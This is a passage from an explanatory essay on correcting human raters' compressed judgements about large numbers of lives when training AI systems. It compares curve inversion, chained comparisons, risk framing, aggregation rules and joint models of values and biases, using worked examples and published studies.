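| 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 90 | 100,000,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000,000 |

This habit produces logarithmic values on the linear scale and linear values on the logarithmic scale. A system that learned from the linear-scale scores would require a 60% chance of success to take the ten-billion gamble, while one that learned from the logarithmic-scale scores would require 0.01%. Yet the raters could have done the same thing both times without thinking about what a life is worth.

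A question without a scale can still suggest an answer. Asking how many times as good it is to save ten billion people as to save a million invites the rater to divide one number by the other and answer 10,000. Smaller steps may be easier to think about, but their errors multiply. There are four tenfold steps between a million and ten billion, so a rater who says each step is twice as good implies a threshold of 1 in 16, while one who says five times as good implies 1 in 625.

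Matching has the same problem when the answer is a probability. A list of chances that falls from 100% to 10% in equal steps suggests that reasonable answers lie in that range, while a list that goes from one in ten to one in a hundred to one in a thousand suggests much smaller answers.

Researchers could randomly assign raters to linear or logarithmic scales, and to lists with different spacing, then compare the exchange rates their answers imply. A large gap would mean that the answers mostly reflect the scale or the list. If a rater gives about the same exchange rate on both scales, that is better evidence of a value they hold, especially if the rate also stays similar when the list changes.

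## Correcting the answers after they are given

Randomly varying the scale can reveal that a rater's exchange rate is unstable, but it doesn't show which rate to use. A developer may also have thousands of old answers and no way to question the raters again. Instead, the developer can try to undo a distortion in the answers mathematically, or ask only easy questions and calculate the answers to hard ones from them.

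### Inverting the curve

Suppose a rater scores outcomes on an open-ended scale where saving one life is worth 1. They give 1.6 to saving ten people, 4 to saving a thousand and 15.8 to saving a million. These scores fit v = n^a with a = 0.2. If the developer believes that the rater values every life equally and only reports values in a compressed way, they can convert a score v back into a number of lives with

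n = v^(1/a).

If the rater gives 100 to preserving the world's coral reefs, the formula makes the reefs worth 100^5, or ten billion lives.

That result is very sensitive to the exponent. If a is 0.22, the same score is worth about 1.2 billion lives, an eighth as many. The developer could easily confuse the two exponents, because their predictions differ by only 5% for ten lives and 15% for a thousand. A rater who wrote 110 instead of 100 would also raise the value of the reefs by 61%. The choice of exponent matters even more for higher scores. A score of one million converts to 10^30 lives with an exponent of 0.20, but to over 500 times fewer with 0.22.

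The developer therefore needs to know how large the distortion is, not just that it exists. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this point about anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what they will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an average over many people may not describe any one of them. Compression also varies. The exponent in the war study depended on the wording, so the developer can't safely use an exponent from one wording to correct answers to another.

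Averaging raters' scores before inverting the curve adds a further error. Suppose two raters value lives linearly, but their scores equal the number of lives saved raised to the power of 0.15 for one and 0.25 for the other. They score saving ten billion people at about 32 and 316, an average of 174. Inverting that average with the mean exponent of 0.2 gives 160 billion lives, 16 times the correct number. The developer should invert each rater's curve separately, which requires enough answers from each rater to fit one.

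Even a curve that fits the rater's answers perfectly doesn't justify the correction. If the rater really values n lives at n^0.2, inverting the curve replaces their values with linear ones. The system also learns nothing from questions that are only about lives, because the method returns the number that the researcher put in the question.

### Building a large comparison from small ones

The researcher can avoid fitting a curve by chaining comparisons, asking how many times as good it is to save ten people as one, then a hundred as ten, and so on up to ten billion. The product of the ten answers is the value of saving ten billion people relative to saving one. If the rater answers "eight" each time, the product is 8^10, or about 1.1 billion. For someone who values every life equally, the correct value is ten billion, so this is about nine times too low, but it is much closer than the 100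 that a rater with an exponent of 0.2 would give if asked directly.

Whether chaining beats a direct question depends on the kind of mistake the rater makes. The table shows two raters who both value lives linearly. One underestimates every ratio by a fifth. The other also judges a tenfold increase as eightfold, but never gives a ratio above 50.

| Questions used to get from one life to ten billion | Rater who takes a fifth off | Rater who stops at 50 |
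|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 8 billion | 50 |
| Five hundredfold steps | 3.3 billion | 310 million |
| Ten tenfold steps | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |

Chaining helps the rater who can't cope with large ratios, but it makes the other rater's answer worse, because each extra question lowers it by another fifth.

Random errors do less damage than a consistent shortfall because they partly cancel. If each of ten answers is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the product is off by a factor of about 3.6. Over the 30 steps from one life to 10^30, answering "eight" instead of "ten" every time gives a total about 800 times too low.

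Reusing a rater's answer about one life and ten for every later step assumes that the ratio is the same at every scale. A rater with the bounded function n/(n + 1,000,000) values saving ten lives almost exactly ten times as much as saving one, so repeating that answer implies that saving ten billion people is worth about ten billion times as much as saving one. But this rater values it only about a million times as much. Asking about every step gives the right ratio for this rater, because the intermediate values cancel out when the answers are multiplied.

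In the last of those steps, however, raters still compare a billion lives with ten billion. Raters who misplace large numbers on a number line may barely tell the two apart. As with person trade-offs in health, a mismatch between the chain's result and a direct answer shows that something has gone wrong, but not which answer to trust.

The ten-billion gamble depends on only four tenfold steps, from a million lives to ten billion. A rater who says each step makes the outcome eight times as good implies that ten billion lives are worth 4,096 times as much as a million. They should therefore accept the gamble at a probability of about 0.024%, compared with 0.01% if value were linear in the number of lives.

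### Turning numbers into risks

A question about a large number of people can also be restated as a question about one person's chance of survival. Suppose ten billion people are in danger, and the rater imagines being one of them without knowing which. The safe programme saves a million people, so the rater's chance of survival is one in 10,000. The gamble saves everyone with probability p, so the rater's chance is p. A rater who only wants to survive will take the gamble if p is above one in 10,000, and can see this without picturing ten billion people.

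But that answer follows from how the researcher set up the question, and would be the same whether the rater cared a great deal about other people or not at all. The question also leaves out what happens to the group as a whole. Under the safe programme, a million people are certain to survive and might rebuild, while the gamble could leave nobody alive. Someone who cares about that difference could reasonably ask for a much higher p.

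Asking about probabilities is more informative when the outcomes differ in kind. Suppose a system must choose between preventing one death and preventing a headache for each of ten billion people. The researcher can ask whether the rater would accept a one-in-ten-billion risk of death to avoid a headache. Someone who would drive to a pharmacy for painkillers probably accepts a larger risk. Across ten billion people, that larger risk amounts to more than one expected death, so their answer favours preventing the headaches. A supporter of limited aggregation would object that accepting a risk yourself is different from letting a particular person die to spare others a headache.

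Errors about small probabilities then replace errors about large numbers, because the same compression that makes people give large numbers too little weight makes them give very small risks too much. Suppose someone would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $100,000 for their life. If their payments were proportional to risk, they would pay a thousandth of a cent to remove a risk of 1 in 10 billion. With the elasticity of 0.22 from the drinking-water study, they would pay about $2.90, which implies a value of $29 billion for the same life.

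Other raters may treat any risk below one in a million as zero. They would accept a risk of one in ten million as readily as one in ten billion, even though, across ten billion people, the first means a thousand deaths and the second means one. The vaccine question in the Ghana and Kenya survey suggests that many people would struggle to tell such risks apart.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that people also judge events as more likely if they can easily recall examples. A rater who had just read about a plane crash might therefore refuse a risk that they would have accepted a week earlier to avoid a headache. A system that treated both answers as expressions of the rater's values would wrongly conclude that the rater now minded headaches less.

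### Asking about one life and adding up by rule

A developer can avoid large numbers by asking raters only about single lives or experiences, then using a moral theory to add up the answers. This follows Broome's advice to rely on theory when tens of billions of people are involved. Its main advantage is that errors stay the same relative size, whereas errors in a chain compound. If a rater overstates the badness of one headache by 20%, the total for ten billion headaches is also 20% too high.

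That offers little reassurance when good and bad outcomes nearly balance. Suppose a world has 7.6 billion happy people and 2.4 billion unhappy ones. If one unhappy life cancels out three happy ones, the total is positive, at 0.4 billion happy lives. If it actually cancels out 3.3, the total is negative. With 10^20 times as many people, the same 10% error would determine whether the system created a vast world or prevented it.

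The choice of rule matters even if the raters make no errors. Suppose they agree that a happy life is worth 1 and an unhappy life −3. The table compares a world of one billion happy people with a larger world of ten billion happy people and one billion unhappy ones. The last two rules are versions of critical-level utilitarianism.

| Rule | Smaller world | Larger world | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
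| Total | 1 billion | 7 billion | Larger |
| Average | 1 | 0.64 | Smaller |
| Total, less 0.5 per person | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Larger |
| Total, less 0.7 per person | 0.3 billion | −0.7 billion | Smaller |

Nothing the raters said about single lives supports one row of the table over another. The developer who chooses the rule therefore decides whether value is linear or bounded, whether it is good to create happy people, and whether enough small harms can outweigh a grave one. Raters and philosophers disagree most on these questions. The developer could show the table to the raters and let them choose a rule, but then the raters' judgements about billions of people would influence the result again.

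This may still be the most transparent of the methods that assume a theory, because people can see the assumption and argue about it. A developer who inverts a curve to get linear values makes an equally large moral choice, but the choice looks like a statistical adjustment.

### Learning the error along with the value

A system might instead jointly learn what raters value and how they make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) demonstrated this early on with a simulated person choosing where to eat. The model allowed for false beliefs and for temptation, in which nearby rewards count for more than they did when the person made a plan. Although the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe only once, the model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, because the doughnuts could have tempted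 them on the way to the cafe. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

The model could reach this conclusion because Evans and colleagues had built in a description of temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a system could learn without such help. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all of the person's biases. They suppose that the system can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

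Any goal can fit the observed behaviour, because for any goal there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces exactly the same actions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only with a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice's call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he has the tens.

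When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, which here means the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. A realistic explanation of a person's behavior has to record the size of every bias, so it is longer than one that says the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so saying that a person pursues a goal fairly well is about as simple as saying that they want the opposite and pursue it equally badly.

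The same problem arises with lives. Suppose a rater values n perceived lives at n^b but perceives n lives as n^c. Their threshold for the ten-billion gamble is then 10^(−4bc), so we can learn only the product bc from their answer. All the raters in the table would answer 16%.

| Value of n perceived lives | How n lives seem | What the rater says | What a system should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n^0.2 | 16% | 0.01% |
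| n^0.5 | n^0.4 | 16% | 1% |
| n^0.2 | n | 16% | 16% |

The last row gives the simplest explanation because it assumes no mistake. A system that favored simple explanations would therefore treat the compression in the rater's answers as part of what the rater values, even if the rater had not understood the numbers.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people probably want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions. Shah and colleagues tested some of them on simulated people who moved around small grids with rewards and penalties and had different biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the chance of slipping.

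Their method assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks and are close to rational. It started from a model of a perfect planner and adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. An agent acting on the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the maximum on average. Without the rational starting point, this fell to 2.6%. Assuming that people were rational except for random noise, without trying to learn their biases, gave 79.7%.

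A variant that first learned from tasks with known rewards reached 89.5%. But learning the planner worked less well than using an exact model of planning when the simulated person was optimal, with this variant recovering 86.9% of the reward and the exact model 98.1%. Shah and colleagues suggested that practical systems would need a middle ground between learning biases from scratch and using what researchers already know about them.

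Assuming that people are nearly rational doesn't help much with large numbers, because it pushes the system towards treating the rater's compression of those numbers as part of their values. Tasks with known goals seem more promising. A researcher could tell the rater to collect as many tokens as possible, then ask what chance of ten billion tokens they would need before giving up a certain million. The right answer is 0.01%. If the rater says 1%, their perception of a number grows as its 0.5 power. Their answer of 16% for lives then implies that the value they place on lives grows as the 0.4 power of the perceived number, and the corrected threshold is 2.5%. This correction assumes that the rater misperceives tokens and lives in the same way and treats risk the same way in both, which may be false if large numbers of deaths also numb their feelings.

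People's mistakes can sometimes help a system learn what they prefer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who could reach for one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the danger, which does show their preference, but the system benefits only if it knows that the person is an optimist.

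According to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), a system can more easily identify how a person trades off two kinds of mistake when that person is less certain of the facts. For example, doctors with very different values will all treat a patient who is certainly ill, but they may disagree about one with a 20% chance of illness. The paper gives conditions under which a system can identify the trade-off exactly, even if the person doesn't choose optimally.

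*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. If a gambler mistakes half of all losses for wins, a machine that pays out 40% of the time seems to pay out 70% of the time. The gambler then behaves exactly like an unbiased person playing a machine that does pay out 70% of the time. An observer who sees the gambler's choices but not the payouts can only guess which person they are watching.

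Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making a machine lose repeatedly. An unbiased person stops playing it, but someone with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, continues. The guarantee covers only biases that depend on the person's beliefs, and the test can fail for a fixed bias. A habit of reading every large number as smaller than it is looks more like a fixed bias, so researchers would need a different intervention, such as explaining the numbers or showing the outcomes side by side.

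### Giving suspect answers less weight

A system can also use a judge to decide which answers to trust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β, the measure of raters' reliability in the reward model's formula. Developers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

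β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. An answer with a 20% probability of bias therefore gets a β of 0.998, while one with a 60% probability gets 0.002 and has almost no effect on the reward model.

The main dataset contained about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer, which they treated as correct, with the most biased one. They simulated biased raters, rather than using people, by marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model gave the correct answer to 2,900 new questions.

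| Language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same β for every comparison, or a random β | about 1.7% |
| Trained with β adjusted for suspected bias | 67.6% |

The 1.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The models had learned the simulated raters' majority view almost perfectly, so the low score partly reflects how the researchers made the data. When the simulated raters were right half the time, the ordinary method scored 47.9% and the adjusted one 82.7%.

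The gain depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. For each bias, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong, and they used known answers to choose k and θ. This help wouldn't be available if nobody knew the right answers.

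Correcting answers afterward could help when only some of the raters misread large numbers. In the earlier example, where 35% of raters did, a perfect judge would discount their answers and raise the gamble's reward advantage from 0.6 back to 4.6. But if every rater made the same mistake, discounting would leave no good answers to learn from.

The judge would also need to identify which answers were mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say risks paternalism, but defend it where long-running experiments show that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for questions with a provable answer. For example, people often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. There is no such proof that a 60% threshold for the ten-billion gamble is wrong. A judge that assumed linear value would discount every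 rater with bounded values, including those who had thought carefully about them.

### A joint model of values and choices

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates values and errors together without a judge. It studies three language models playing games in which each player received ten tokens a round for up to five rounds. The players could spend tokens on a shared benefit, contribute to prevent a loss, or draw on a common resource.

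Their method estimates how much a player cares about its own tokens, its partner's tokens, inequality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates how far ahead the player plans, how much it discounts later rounds, how consistently it picks the better action, how often it repeats itself and how often it acts at random. A small contribution might mean that the player cares little about its partner, or that it failed to consider later rounds. The method assigns a probability to each explanation.

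Estimating both parts predicted new choices better than assuming that the players planned perfectly. The estimates also carried over from one game to another, where they usually predicted actions at least as accurately as predictions that combined the values in the players' instructions with perfect planning. Answers to standard questionnaires about preferences carried over less well. Models with no instructions about what to value gave a partner's tokens about as much weight as their own when answering the questionnaires, but gave the partner's tokens almost no weight in the games.

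Good predictions don't prove that the method separated values from errors correctly, and Abels and colleagues say that the method doesn't establish a unique separation. They tested it by telling the models what to value. The estimated values broadly matched the instructions, but in the resource game, models told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.42 out of 1. Either the models didn't follow the instruction or the method estimated their values incorrectly.

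The method also relies on a version of the near-rationality assumption, because it starts by favouring explanations in which players maximise their values. Its value function is linear in tokens and in environmental benefits, so it could explain compressed choices only as errors or as a different balance of concerns, not as diminishing value. To apply the method to large numbers of lives, researchers would have to add a parameter for the shape of value, which would bring back the problem of separating b from c.

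### What the corrections assume

The table applies each method to the rater who asks for a 16% chance in the ten-billion gamble, using the figures from the examples above.

| Method | Assumption about true value | Corrected threshold | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the curve | Linear | 0.01%, or 0.023% if the exponent is 0.22 | Judgements of war deaths, in which the exponent changed with the wording |
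| Chaining | No fixed shape, but small comparisons are more accurate | 0.024% if each tenfold step seems eightfold | Health surveys with up to a million patients, in which inconsistent answers were common |
| Turning numbers into risks | Everyone's risk counts equally and adds up | 0.01% | Surveys about risks of a few in 1,000, which many people misjudged |
| Adding up by rule | Whatever the chosen theory implies | 0.01% if the theory is linear | Arguments about imagined populations |
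| Learning the error | A known form for both the value and the error | 2.5% with the token test | Simulated grids, questions with known answers and games with ten tokens a round |

Three of the methods can give exactly 0.01%, but each does so by assuming linear value, so their agreement is not independent evidence that this threshold is right. Chaining and the token test can also support the rater's original answer. A rater who says that each tenfold step makes an outcome only 1.6 times as good, and who handles tokens perfectly, would still have a threshold of about 16% after both corrections. A developer who doesn't want to assume that compression is a mistake should therefore start with these two methods. However, the experiments on learning errors provide little evidence of how well the token test would work with billions of lives.
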